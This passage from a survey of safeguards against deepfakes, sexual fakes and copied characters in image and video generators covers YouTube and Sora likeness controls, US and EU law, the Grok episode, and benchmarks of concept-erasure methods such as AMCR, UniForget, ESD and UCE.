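2. She proves who she is with a government-issued identity document and a short video of her face. Verification can take up to five days.
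3. YouTube makes a template of her face from that video and from her own uploads.
4. The system scans each newly uploaded video once and compares the faces in it with the enrolled templates.
5. She reviews the possible matches. For each, she can ask for removal on privacy grounds, file a copyright complaint if the video reuses her footage, or leave it online.
6. If she asks for removal, YouTube's staff decide whether the video breaks its privacy rules.

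The proof of identity keeps strangers from enrolling as the actor and taking down her videos. The review is needed because a face match doesn't show that anyone used AI. YouTube warns that the tool may also return ordinary footage of the actor, which its privacy rules don't allow her to remove.

YouTube opened its likeness detection tool to established creators in October 2025, to a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists in March 2026, and to every creator aged 18 or over in May (Rijo, *Likeness detection*, 2026). Since April, celebrities have been able to join through their agencies, even without a YouTube channel (YouTube, *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry*, 2026). The tool is still experimental and unavailable in some countries, and it does not scan videos uploaded before a person enrols.

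YouTube's likeness detection tool at first matched only faces, so it would have missed a cloned voice over a picture of a landscape. In September 2026, YouTube added voice matching to make the tool's results more accurate, according to *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026). *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026) describes a tool that YouTube began offering on 4 December to detect AI imitations of a participating artist's singing voice.

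It is hard to judge how well this works. In April 2026, eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* reported that YouTube had called the number of removals so far "very small". That could mean harmful fakes are rare, the system misses them, or people choose to leave most matches online.

Since August 2026, a match can also lead to a likeness claim, which can block a video completely. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) lists the grounds on which an uploader can object: the person consented; the video is parody, satire or in the public interest; the video wasn't altered or made with AI; or the person isn't in it.

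Face matching directly helps assess only the last of these grounds. Another program can look for signs of AI, but someone has to check the evidence of consent and judge whether the video is satire. YouTube lists likeness claims in the same menu as matches from Content ID, its system for finding copies of registered music and video. Rijo points out that the two share little beyond their effect. Content ID compares a fingerprint with a database of works, while a likeness claim is a complaint by a person or their representative.

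### Permission for a particular use

YouTube's register lets people object after someone has uploaded a video. An image or video generator has to decide before it makes anything, so it needs a record of what each person has allowed. For the actor, an entry might name the studio, the film poster as the permitted use, and the date on which the licence ends. When a request arrives, the service would proceed in this order:

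1. It checks whether the prompt names an enrolled person or an uploaded photograph matches one.
2. It looks for a current licence that covers this customer.
3. It compares the stated purpose with the licence.
4. It generates the picture or refuses, and records the decision.

The service can verify the customer and the date, but it has to take the customer's word for the purpose. If the licensed poster later appears in an advertisement, the platform running the ad would need access to the same record to notice the misuse.

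OpenAI built a version of this into its Sora video app, launched in September 2025. Users enrolled by recording a short video with sound, which verified their identity and captured their face and voice. They then chose who could put them in a video, and could later withdraw permission or delete videos they appeared in. OpenAI soon let them add written limits, such as no political commentary. At launch, the app blocked depictions of living people who had not enrolled.

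That default protects private people better than a list of objectors because it covers people who don't know the service exists. The check can also be a one-to-one comparison between an uploaded face and the account holder, so false matches don't accumulate as more people join. But the rule also blocks harmless requests, such as animating an old photograph of the user's grandmother. The exemption for historical figures also caused trouble. In October 2025, OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request after users made disrespectful videos of him.

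Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* attributes the closure to a cull of side projects that used a lot of computing power, and notes that xAI and Google continued to work on video. People who had set limits in Sora on the use of their likeness would have to set them again elsewhere, because permissions given to one company's app don't bind its competitors.

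Other controls are cruder. In 2025, Google's developer interface for its Veo video model had a setting that could exclude people altogether or allow only adults. The setting restricted a class of people, which a classifier can recognise without a register, but it did not check whether a particular adult had agreed to be depicted.

### The cost of storing faces

A register has to keep a record of the actor's face to protect it. YouTube stores her face video, the template and her full legal name for up to three years after she last signs in, and deletes them if she turns the feature off. It keeps details from her identity document separately, in her payments profile. When she requests a removal, the reviewers may see a still from her face video.

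A register of face templates is more sensitive than a register of works. A leaked hash of a portrait can help someone find copies of it, but a leaked face template could help them identify the actor in photographs of a protest or a clinic, at least if they have the network that produced the template. She also can't change her face after a leak, as she could a password.

To find enrolled faces, the system has to scan everyone in a new video, including children and people who never signed up. YouTube says it immediately discards the data if a face matches nobody in the register, and says the tool cannot identify people who have not enrolled. Enrolled people give their consent, but for everyone else the company relies on what data protection law calls legitimate interests. Illinois generally requires companies to get written consent before they collect scans of a person's face.

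YouTube does not use enrolment data to train Google's generative models without consent. A separate, optional checkbox lets YouTube use the templates to improve detection. Enrolling may be worthwhile for a celebrity whose face already appears in fake advertisements, but a private person who has never seen a fake of herself would have to hand over an identity document and a face video for protection on one platform.

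### Parody, news and criticism

People can't expect to veto every depiction of themselves. A satirical video of a minister uses his face without permission, and would lose its point with someone else's. A news report may need to show a fake to expose it. Neither a face matcher nor a model trained not to reproduce the minister's likeness can make an exception for these uses, because both restrict depictions based only on who is shown.

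YouTube therefore leaves the decision to reviewers. Tech.co's *YouTube Now Lets You Report AI-Generated Videos That Look Like You* reports that they consider whether the video is realistic, whether it uniquely identifies the person, and whether it has value as parody, satire or information of public interest. They also consider whether it shows a public figure doing something sensitive, such as committing a crime. Under these criteria, a crude cartoon of the minister should stay up, but reviewers might remove a lifelike video of him taking a bribe.

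The stakes of likeness detection rose when officials and candidates gained access to it. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* promises to preserve parody and satire that criticises world leaders, and states that detection does not guarantee removal. But because a likeness claim can now block a video, an uploader may have to defend a parody after the public has lost access to it. A week's delay matters far more for criticism just before an election than for a comedy sketch. According to Rijo's report on the new categories, the August announcement did not state how long a review takes or how many disputes succeed.

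### Likeness law

In the United States, protection of likeness comes mainly from state law. Many states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control commercial uses of their name or image. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, extends this to a person's voice, real or simulated. It also covers anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a person's likeness or voice without authorisation. An add-on trained to imitate one singer could fit that description, but a general image model probably would not.

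Since 2025, California law has made a contract term that lets a studio use a digital replica in place of a performer's own work unenforceable if the term lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and no lawyer or union represented the performer in negotiating it. An actor who signs away "all uses, for ever" without such representation may therefore keep her rights, so the studio has good reason to write down the same details that a consent register needs.

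The NO FAKES bill would create a federal right protecting the voice and visual likeness of all Americans from unauthorised AI clones (Ripon Advance, *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, 2026). Platforms would have to remove fakes that the person portrayed had not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026 and sent it to the full Senate (Siler, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*, 2026). It had still not passed in late November, when the head of the talent agency CAA was urging Congress to act (Galindo, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*, 2026).

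The main dispute is over free speech. An earlier, 2025 version of the bill made exceptions for news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, but critics doubt that such exceptions would work in practice. In *Tell Congress*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argues that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship without targeting the real privacy harms of AI replicas. Before the committee vote, Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reported that platforms could be liable for up to $750,000 per work and would have to monitor for replicas. A platform that faces a much larger penalty for leaving up a fake than for removing a parody will tend to remove both. The critics' concern is therefore reasonable, though platforms already make such mistakes with copyright complaints, and without a federal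 right, people in states with weak laws have little legal protection.

In 2025, Denmark's government proposed an amendment to the country's copyright act, originally planned to take effect on 31 March 2026. It would prohibit people from sharing realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without consent, and the protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. The amendment would cover private people as well as performers, and they would not need to show that their likeness has commercial value. Satire, parody and social criticism would be exempt unless the imitation is disinformation that could seriously harm someone else's rights or interests. The amendment would not cover a picture that someone generates but never shares.

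## Outputs that fall under two definitions

A fake nude of an actor belongs to a harmful content category and also uses her likeness without permission. A new picture of Mario, Nintendo's video-game plumber, falls between the definitions of a copied work and a harmful content category, because it may not copy any existing image but is far more specific than a category such as violence. A safeguard designed for only one definition handles both kinds of image badly.

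### Sexual images of real people

A nudity filter on its own blocks classical nudes and pictures of adult performers who agreed to them. If its labels cover only genitals and breasts, it also lets through a fake picture of the actor posed humiliatingly in a bikini. If the operator adds labels for bellies and armpits, the filter blocks holiday photographs too. No list of body parts solves this, because a picture of someone in a bikini can be harmless or abusive depending on who she is and whether she agreed to it.

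An identity filter on its own would catch the fake if it recognised the actor, but it would also block her film poster and every news illustration of her. The obvious remedy is to block a picture only if both detectors fire. Suppose each catches 90% of its targets and their errors are independent:

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

If two detectors must both flag a picture, and each catches 90% with independent errors, the pair catches 81%. Misses nearly double, from 10% to 19%. The pair can catch up to 90% if both detectors miss the same dark or blurry pictures, but only 80% if they never miss the same picture. With independent errors, each detector would have to catch about 95% for the pair to catch 90%.

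In return, the service blocks far fewer acceptable pictures. Suppose the first detector wrongly flags 5% of non-sexual pictures and the second wrongly matches 2% of pictures of other people:

| Picture | Sexual-content detector fires | Identity detector fires | Both fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nude of the actor | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Ordinary portrait of the actor | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Lawful nude of someone else | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
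| Ordinary portrait of someone else | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |

The operator can use some of this margin to lower both thresholds and catch more fakes. But the 81% applies only to people in the register. If a teacher has never enrolled, the identity detector has nothing to match her with, and the two detectors together will miss almost every fake of her.

When a user uploads a photograph for editing, the service can check whether it shows a real person, which is simpler than identifying who it is. It can then block edits of real people at a lower sexual-content score than pictures of invented people, for example 0.3 instead of 0.8. The lower threshold would block many bikini pictures as well as nudes. It would also stop a swimwear shop from editing its own catalogue, unless the service could check that the people pictured had agreed.

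Harm-agnostic suppression is hard to limit to images that both contain nudity and depict a particular actor. An operator can't responsibly collect fake nudes of her as a negation set, and if the person were a child, collecting them would be a crime. Mixing ordinary nudes with ordinary photographs of her doesn't help, because the program would steer away from all nudity and from every picture of her.

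In principle, the program could estimate the two probabilities separately and multiply them. If a noisy image has a 90% chance of becoming a nude and an independent 90% chance of showing the actor, the chance of both is 0.81, and the Safe Denoiser's exact weight is 0.81 / 0.19 ≈ 4.3. For an ordinary portrait with the same 90% chance of showing her but a 5% chance of nudity, the weight is 0.045 / 0.955 ≈ 0.05. The program could then steer away from the nude references alone, which would leave the actor in the picture, clothed. Kim and colleagues did not test this, and it would need better probability estimates than closeness to a set of examples provides.

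### The Grok episode

In late 2025 and early 2026, many users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress real women and children in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at at least 23,000, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Research cited in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that Grok produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

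xAI, the company that built Grok, first limited image generation and editing. On 14 January 2026 it went further, Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports, and announced that the Grok account would no longer edit "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". This applied to all users. X also blocked the generation of such images in places where they are illegal, according to DW, and restricted image creation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers, as Channels TV (2026) reported. The following day, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the editing block was not yet working.

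The new rule combines both definitions. It covers more than nudity, but only for real people, and it does not require anyone to enrol. It also applies regardless of consent, so a user can't edit a photograph of herself to show her in a bikini. That limitation seems reasonable, since the service had no means of checking whose photograph a user had uploaded. The subscription requirement is a much weaker safeguard, because it makes abusers easier to trace but doesn't stop them from making the images.

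According to Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn, in *csam*, police have since arrested several people for using Grok to produce child sexual abuse material, in some cases after reports from X. Many people have sued xAI over the images, and in July 2026 xAI sued a user. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation in October.

### What developers and hosting sites can prevent

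xAI could change Grok's rules because it runs the service. A developer can't do that for a model people have already downloaded, so its choices before release matter more. Here the combination of conditions helps. To make a sexual fake, a model has to be able to draw sexual content and to reproduce a particular person's appearance. Removing either ability is enough, and a developer can remove the first without knowing who needs protection.

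Kamachee and colleagues looked for signs that such choices affect abuse. They counted how often each of ten popular families of video models with downloadable weights appeared in searches of online communities. On Reddit, two families accounted for 86% of the results in explicit forums but 40% in the others. This is a rough measure because it counts search results and treats explicit material in general as a proxy for fakes of real people.

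Their best evidence comes from three generations of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained version 1 on web images that included pornography, filtered out adult content for version 2, and then apparently stopped filtering for SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues counted the modified versions that users had shared on Civitai, a site for sharing models:

| Original model | Versions tagged as explicit | Explicit versions per other version |
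|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The number of explicit versions fell by a factor of about 200 with version 2, but the ratio implies that the number of other versions also fell, by a factor of about 80, so most of the drop reflects how few people used version 2 at all. The filter probably caused part of that unpopularity, since some users wrote that they had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't produce explicit images. Their leaving helps prevent abuse, but it gives developers a commercial reason not to filter.

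Filtering looks more effective in the Civitai figures than in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, where most unsafe output remained. They measured many kinds of unsafe content under adversarial prompts, whereas the Civitai figures show which models people chose for explicit content. A moderate loss of quality might lead those users to choose another model.

The ten video developers published little about their safeguards. One developer, whose model family is among the most used, wrote a single sentence about filtering its training data. None reported testing whether users could restore a model's ability to generate explicit content through further training. Such tests matter because modified versions of models cause much of the harm. Kamachee and colleagues cite one unlearning method that withstood 2,500 steps of further training, but they describe most current methods as brittle.

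Hosting sites can restrict models that copy a person's appearance. In May 2025, Civitai banned models made to recreate real people. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another large site, where some remained for almost five months.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards are still useful once unsafe models are in circulation, because making misuse take more effort reduces harm even when it can't prevent it. The Grok episode supports their argument. Unsafe models had been available for years, but a popular app that required no skill still produced thousands of sexualised images an hour.

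### The Take It Down Act

In the United States, the main federal law on these images is the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). It makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery", an intimate image of an identifiable person that a reasonable viewer could not distinguish from a real one. For an adult, prosecutors must also show that:

- she did not consent to publication;
- she had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting;
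- the image is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher intended harm or caused it.

Two detectors cannot establish that all these conditions are met. A birthmark can make someone identifiable, but a face detector would miss it. Consent to making an image is not consent to publishing it, so publishing a file on a website can be a crime even when keeping it on the actor's phone is lawful. The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from an earlier statute that covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct, so many of Grok's bikini pictures would probably not qualify.

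The maximum sentence under the Take It Down Act is two years for an offence against an adult and three years for one against a child. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, September 2026) reported that the first person sentenced under the Act received 15 years. His crimes included threats of violence and both real and AI-generated images, so his sentence is a poor guide to the punishment for a single fake image.

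The Act's duties for platforms took effect on 19 May 2026. They cover services open to the public that mainly host users' content, and those that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. A generator that returns pictures only to the user who requested them may not qualify. The removal process works as follows:

1. The person shown, or someone authorised to act for her, sends a signed written request.
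2. She identifies the image, states in good faith that she did not consent, and gives her contact details.
3. Within 48 hours of receiving a valid request, the platform removes the image.
4. Within the same period, it makes reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies".

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces these duties. In its guidance, the FTC says the person doesn't have to report each duplicate and warns of penalties of $53,088 per violation. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the agency sent warning letters to a dozen companies the day after the duties took effect. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (September 2026), the FTC asked people to report platforms that miss the deadline.

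A platform is not liable if it removes an image in good faith and the image later turns out to be lawful. As with the NO FAKES bill, a platform that is unsure will therefore tend to remove the image. This helps victims, but someone could also use a false request to take down a lawful image.

### Finding the copies

The duty to remove copies turns a harm that depends on category and identity into the problem of finding copies of a particular file. Once the actor reports a picture, the platform can use it as a reference to find matching files without having to recognise her or judge the content. Hashes work well for this.

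However, the word "identical" limits which copies the Act covers. A perceptual hash can find a copy saved at lower quality, but the Act doesn't say whether such a copy is identical, and Orrick considers the meaning of "reasonable efforts" unclear. A second fake made from the same holiday photograph is a different picture, so the actor has to report it separately.

Victims can also act before a picture spreads. StopNCII.org serves adults. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs Take It Down, a service with the same name as the Act, for people whose images show them as minors. For each service, a program on the victim's device computes a hash of the picture, and the service passes the hash to participating companies without receiving the picture. The FTC encourages platforms to add hashes of the images they remove so that other platforms can block them.

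Hash matching avoids the privacy risks of a register of faces. But to hash a picture, the victim needs a copy of it, and someone making fakes can produce new ones faster than she can hash them.

### Bans on "nudification" tools

The EU's ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Such a ban can apply before anyone has made or published an image, whereas the 48-hour period in the American law begins only after a victim has found one.

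A prohibited tool is harder to define than a prohibited picture, because general image editors can do what specialised apps do. Minnesota has also passed a ban on nudify apps, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick, in *nudify*, condemns such apps but argues that the law is far too broad and that xAI has a good case. If a legislature defines the tool narrowly, developers can avoid the ban by offering a general editor, but a broad definition may cover ordinary software.

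Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement of the rules it has. The Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission is investigating Grok under the Act. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned companies in the UK that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

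### Why copyright treats characters and styles differently

Like a real person, a fictional character is recognisable in scenes that nobody has drawn before, and its owner can license some uses and refuse others. A new picture of Mario on a beach may not closely match any existing image, so no single picture can serve as the reference for a copy-detection score. But a character is easier to represent with examples than a person is, because its designer fixed its appearance. Mario nearly always wears the same cap and overalls, while a real person changes clothes and grows older.

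Copyright protects expression but not ideas, and US courts can treat a character as protected expression if it is distinctive and recognisable wherever it appears. A style, such as loose brushwork in muted colours, is usually left free for other artists to use, because protecting it would let one painter stop others from working in the same way. A new scene with Mario may therefore infringe copyright, while a new scene in a living painter's style usually won't, unless it also copies the composition or details of a particular painting.

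An operator who wants to follow this distinction needs a safeguard that generalises from pictures of Mario to new scenes with Mario, but not from a painting to everything in its style. The Safe Denoiser's test with *The Scream* went beyond this distinction because the references removed Munch's style. An operator may still refuse requests for living artists' styles as a policy choice, but copyright law does not generally require it.

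Some characters also involve a real person's likeness. A picture of Iron Man without his helmet may show the face of the actor who played him, so a licence from the studio may not be enough.

### Descriptions that produce a known character

A filter for characters' names is easy to get around, even by accident. *AMCR* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a prompt for a plumber with a red hat and blue trousers can produce Mario, and one for red and yellow iron armour can produce Iron Man.

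This happens because of the training data. If most of the training pictures that fit the description show Mario, he dominates the predicted image early in sampling, much as a duplicated picture does. Yin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which may make the problem worse. But a model that had learned the distribution of its training data perfectly would also draw Mario most of the time, because the description usually refers to him.

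Their system, AMCR, starts by rewriting the prompt. A language model splits it into parts such as subject, clothing and colours. The program then compares each phrase *s* with a list of phrases associated with protected characters and logos, and takes the highest cosine similarity as its risk. It replaces the riskiest phrases first, choosing the replacement *c* with the highest

score(*c*) = λ × (reduction in risk) + (1 − λ) × similarity(*c*, *s*)

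For example, suppose λ is 0.5. If replacing "red cap" with "grey cap" reduces the risk by 0.3 and the two phrases have a similarity of 0.8, "grey cap" scores 0.55. If "hat" reduces the risk by 0.1 and has a similarity of 0.9, it scores 0.50, so the program chooses "grey cap". In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, a cheerful plumber in a red cap and blue overalls becomes a smiling technician in neutral colours. This avoids Mario, but a user who wanted a real plumber in a red cap doesn't get one.

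AMCR also uses the model's cross-attention to find regions that might copy a reference image, then compares those regions instead of averaging over the whole picture. This should help it detect a small copied logo in a large scene. On 4,000 test images that people had rated for similarity, its accuracy was 73.5%, compared with 43.1% for SSCD. The gap was much smaller on images from LAION-5B, a large web collection, where AMCR scored 59.3% and SSCD 57.3%.

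These comparisons are weak evidence. Yin and colleagues report that pixel distance, the simplest method, has an accuracy of 0.307 and an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) of 0.573 on LAION-5B. F1 cannot exceed 0.47 when accuracy is 0.307, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or come from a different calculation. AMCR's final part fine-tunes the model to avoid the reference images, but they show only example pictures for it, so it is unclear how often this fine-tuning prevents a character from appearing.

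### Pruning without a list of targets

AMCR needs a list of characters, which can never be complete. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unconsciously Forget*, propose a method called UniForget that needs none. They use only 256 harmless captions, selected with GPT-4o to exclude protected content, and train a mask that switches off parts of the model. The program minimises

average squared change in the images + β × share of parts still active

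The first term keeps the pictures for harmless captions close to the original model's. The second favors removing parts, and a larger β makes the program remove more of them. If removing a part adds 0.001 to the first term but subtracts 0.002 from the second, the program removes it. Jin and colleagues expect this to remove parts that mainly reproduce memorized characters, because the model hardly uses them for harmless captions.

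They tested UniForget on the image model FLUX with 3,800 prompts and asked GPT-4o whether each picture contained protected content. The medium setting switched off 9.5% of the parts and the strong setting 16.3%:

| Prompts | Original model | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anime | 68.7% | 30.3% | 16.3% |
| Comics | 42.6% | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Films | 37.1% | 23.3% | 16.6% |
| Celebrities | 43.2% | 17.4% | 5.3% |

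This is a large reduction for a method that uses no targets, but the true rates are uncertain. GPT-4o flagged protected content in 42.6% of the original model's pictures of comic characters, while another judge, LLaVA, flagged it in 90.5%. After medium pruning, these rates fell to 10.2% and 41.5%. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can be inconsistent and sometimes flag pictures that copy nothing.

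Pruning damaged ordinary images more on LAION captions than on captions of everyday scenes. With medium pruning, FID rose only from 32.0 to 32.4 on everyday scenes, but from 42.1 to 50.9 on LAION captions. Strong pruning raised the LAION figure to 62.1. This suggests that the method also removes some unusual but harmless content, since 256 captions can't cover everything a model should still be able to draw. Brief retraining lowered the strongly pruned model's FID on everyday scenes to 31.5, while detection of protected content rose by only about two percentage points.

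UniForget can't guarantee that any particular character disappears, so removing Darth Vader after a studio complains would still require a targeted method. It also doesn't reduce nudity, perhaps because the parts of the model that generate naked bodies also generate clothed ones. Concept Ablation reduced nudity on the I2P prompts from 30.3% to 17.4% in the original model, and the rate was 18.1% when Jin and colleagues combined it with medium pruning. An operator can therefore use the two methods together, with UniForget for characters and celebrities and Concept Ablation for a harmful category such as nudity. A licensed studio would need an unpruned copy of the model, because pruning affects all users, including those with permission.

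### The Midjourney cases

Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in 2025 because it could produce characters such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader, and Warner Bros. sued a few months later (Сизов, *Midjourney*, 2026). Midjourney argues that training on pictures of protected characters is fair use. The studios' lead lawyer has said that they want only to stop the company from copying their films and shows, not to close it.

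In June 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some information about their own use of AI but rejected Midjourney's broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. Moon (2026) reports in *Midjourney wants the Hollywood studios that sued it to show the court* that Midjourney then asked the court for more. Midjourney hopes to show that the studios also train AI on protected material without a licence.

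On 29 September, the judge approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to copy all the images and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its models into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image*, 2026). The lawyers could then count how many pictures of Darth Vader each version was trained on, which would help explain why a vague description produces images of him.

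None of these orders decides whether the pictures infringe copyright or whether the training was fair use. The two sides also disagree about Midjourney's responsibility for what its users make. Midjourney wants to narrow the case, citing a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. The studios reply that the ruling still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports. If the court accepts the studios' reading, evidence that Midjourney advertised its ability to draw their characters could matter more than whether it filtered the characters' names.

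## Testing safeguards across the three kinds of target

A fair test of a safeguard needs varied inputs that could produce the target, a detector suited to that target, and a retention set of permitted content that the safeguard should not affect. A test designed for one kind of target can give the wrong result for another. For example, if the model generates a new picture of the actor on a beach, a safeguard meant to protect a photographer's portrait of her has succeeded, but one meant to protect her likeness has failed.

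### Inputs and retention sets

To test the protection of a single work, researchers can try its original caption, reworded captions and many samples of starting noise. If the model's weights are published, they also need to search for embeddings that reproduce the work, within a limit such as the 50 steps that Kowalczuk and colleagues allowed. Tests for a harmful content category need indirect descriptions, prompts in other languages and automated attacks. Tests for a person's likeness should include names, nicknames and, if the system accepts them, photographs.

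Researchers also have to run the same prompts on the unprotected model, since a prompt that never produces the target can't show that a safeguard works. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) keeps a prompt only if the original model produces the concept in five images out of five. This filter gives clear results but favours direct prompts. A vague prompt that produces the target 30% of the time would pass about once in 400 times (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024), yet a user who generated 20 images from it would almost certainly get the target at least once.

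The retention set for a work should contain other pictures of the same subject. Kim, Lee and colleagues built a similar set for memorized images in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They altered each image's prompt, generated 128 pictures from the new prompt and separated the copies from the rest. The pictures that were not copies are useful for testing because a safeguard against copying should still allow them.

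The retention set for gore or nudity should cover surgical photographs, anatomical drawings, classical nudes and whatever else the policy permits. The set for the actor should cover people who look like her and people who share her name. If the service honours licences, that set should also include requests for her film poster.

A test of whether erasure leaves other content intact is too easy if that content is chosen at random. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) used the erasure method ESD to remove celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A detector then recognised other, randomly chosen celebrities in 78.1% of the model's pictures of them, compared with 78.7% before erasure. For the five celebrities that ChatGPT listed as most similar to each target, recognition fell from 82.2% to 68.6%. After harmful content was erased, the model drew random objects nearly as well as before, but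 its success rate with harmless concepts that resembled the target fell from 63.1% to 48.0%.

### Rankings change with the target

Few studies test the same methods on several kinds of target. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024; published at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025) tested seven unlearning methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its 33 targets are ten celebrities, ten fictional characters, ten artists' styles and three kinds of harmful content. For each target, a language model wrote about 10,000 prompts that added details such as clothing or an action.

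Moon and colleagues used the GIPHY detector for celebrities and Q16 for harmful content. For characters and styles, a vision-language model compared each picture with three examples from the original model. These are the percentages of images in which the detector found the target:

| Method | Celebrities | Characters | Styles | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 68.3 | 63.8 | 64.7 |
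| Safe Latent Diffusion | 1.2 | 34.9 | 21.3 | 33.9 |
| Concept Ablation | 2.2 | 33.0 | 41.3 | 43.8 |
| ESD | 8.5 | 4.7 | 9.8 | 34.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 3.4 | 36.3 | 60.3 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.2 | 16.3 | 19.9 | 32.7 |
| Receler | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 27.2 |
| MACE | 0.2 | 5.0 | 19.6 | 34.4 |

Receler, which trains a small add-on to suppress the target, had the lowest rate for everything except celebrities. UCE was slightly better for celebrities but hardly reduced harmful content. Moon and colleagues suggest that harmful content is hard to remove because so many words can describe it. This would especially affect UCE, because it relies on a list of words.

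Receler's low rates came with more damage to related content than UCE caused. To measure this damage, Moon and colleagues chose the 100 dictionary words closest to each target by CLIP score and requested a photograph of each. The original model produced the right subject in 59% of images, compared with 54% for UCE and 32% for Receler. After Receler erased Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character, the share of banana requests that produced a banana fell from eight in ten to one in ten.

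Moon and colleagues also ranked the methods on nine measures, including image quality and speed. UCE had the best average rank, 2.8, followed by Receler with 3.3. An operator who relied on that average to choose a method for suppressing gore would pick UCE, even though it left harmful content in 60% of images. UCE does well on image quality partly because it changes the model so little, which also explains why so much harmful content remains.

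The prompts affect the results too. On the I2P prompts, the unmodified model produced harmful content in 33.9% of images, about half its rate on the new prompts. When Moon and colleagues translated some of their own prompts into five European languages, the unmodified model's rate was 32.2% and MACE's was 35.4%. Testing in English alone would not have shown that MACE gave no protection in the other languages.

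Wei and colleagues covered more targets, with 206 concepts in five domains: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, seven kinds of harmful content and 30 brand logos. Some of their prompts named the target and others only described it. The table gives the percentage of images in which the detectors did not find the target, so higher figures are better. It omits a fifth method, which they ran on a different model:

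| Method | Celebrities, named | Logos, named | Harmful content, named | Harmful content, long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 57.3 | 47.1 | 60.6 |
| Concept Ablation | 71.0 | 72.7 | 59.5 | 66.0 |
| ESD | 96.8 | 90.1 | 80.5 | 70.7 |
| UCE | 99.7 | 93.6 | 62.4 | 66.7 |
| MACE | 97.3 | 89.8 | 81.4 | 65.5 |

UCE again did best for celebrities and much worse for harmful content. MACE was slightly ahead of ESD when the prompt named the harmful category, but ESD led when the prompt described it at length. On these longer prompts, MACE scored only five points higher than the unmodified model.

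The first row, for the unmodified model, is the baseline for the other scores. The detector recognised no logo in 57.3% of that model's images, so a safeguard that did nothing would also score 57.3. UCE reduced the share of images with a recognisable logo from 42.7% to 6.4%, a cut of about 85%. Descriptions of celebrities hardly test a safeguard, because the unmodified model failed to draw the right person from them more than 92% of the time.

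### The Push-Pull evaluation

In October 2026, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, compared their own method with seven others on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They chose four celebrities, four artists' styles, four characters or products, and nudity. Their method, PPAA, changes the cross-attention weights so that the model's representation of a name moves away from its original direction but keeps some similarity to a general term, such as "person". Training reduces two penalties:

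push = max(cos(new, old) − *m*, 0)

pull = max(0.4 − cos(new, general) / cos(old, general), 0)

A smaller *m* pushes the name further from its original meaning. The pull term penalizes the name for keeping less than 40% of its original similarity to the general term. For example, if "Rihanna" starts with a similarity of 0.5 to "person", the penalty applies below 0.2. The penalty should make the model draw some other person instead of an unrelated object.

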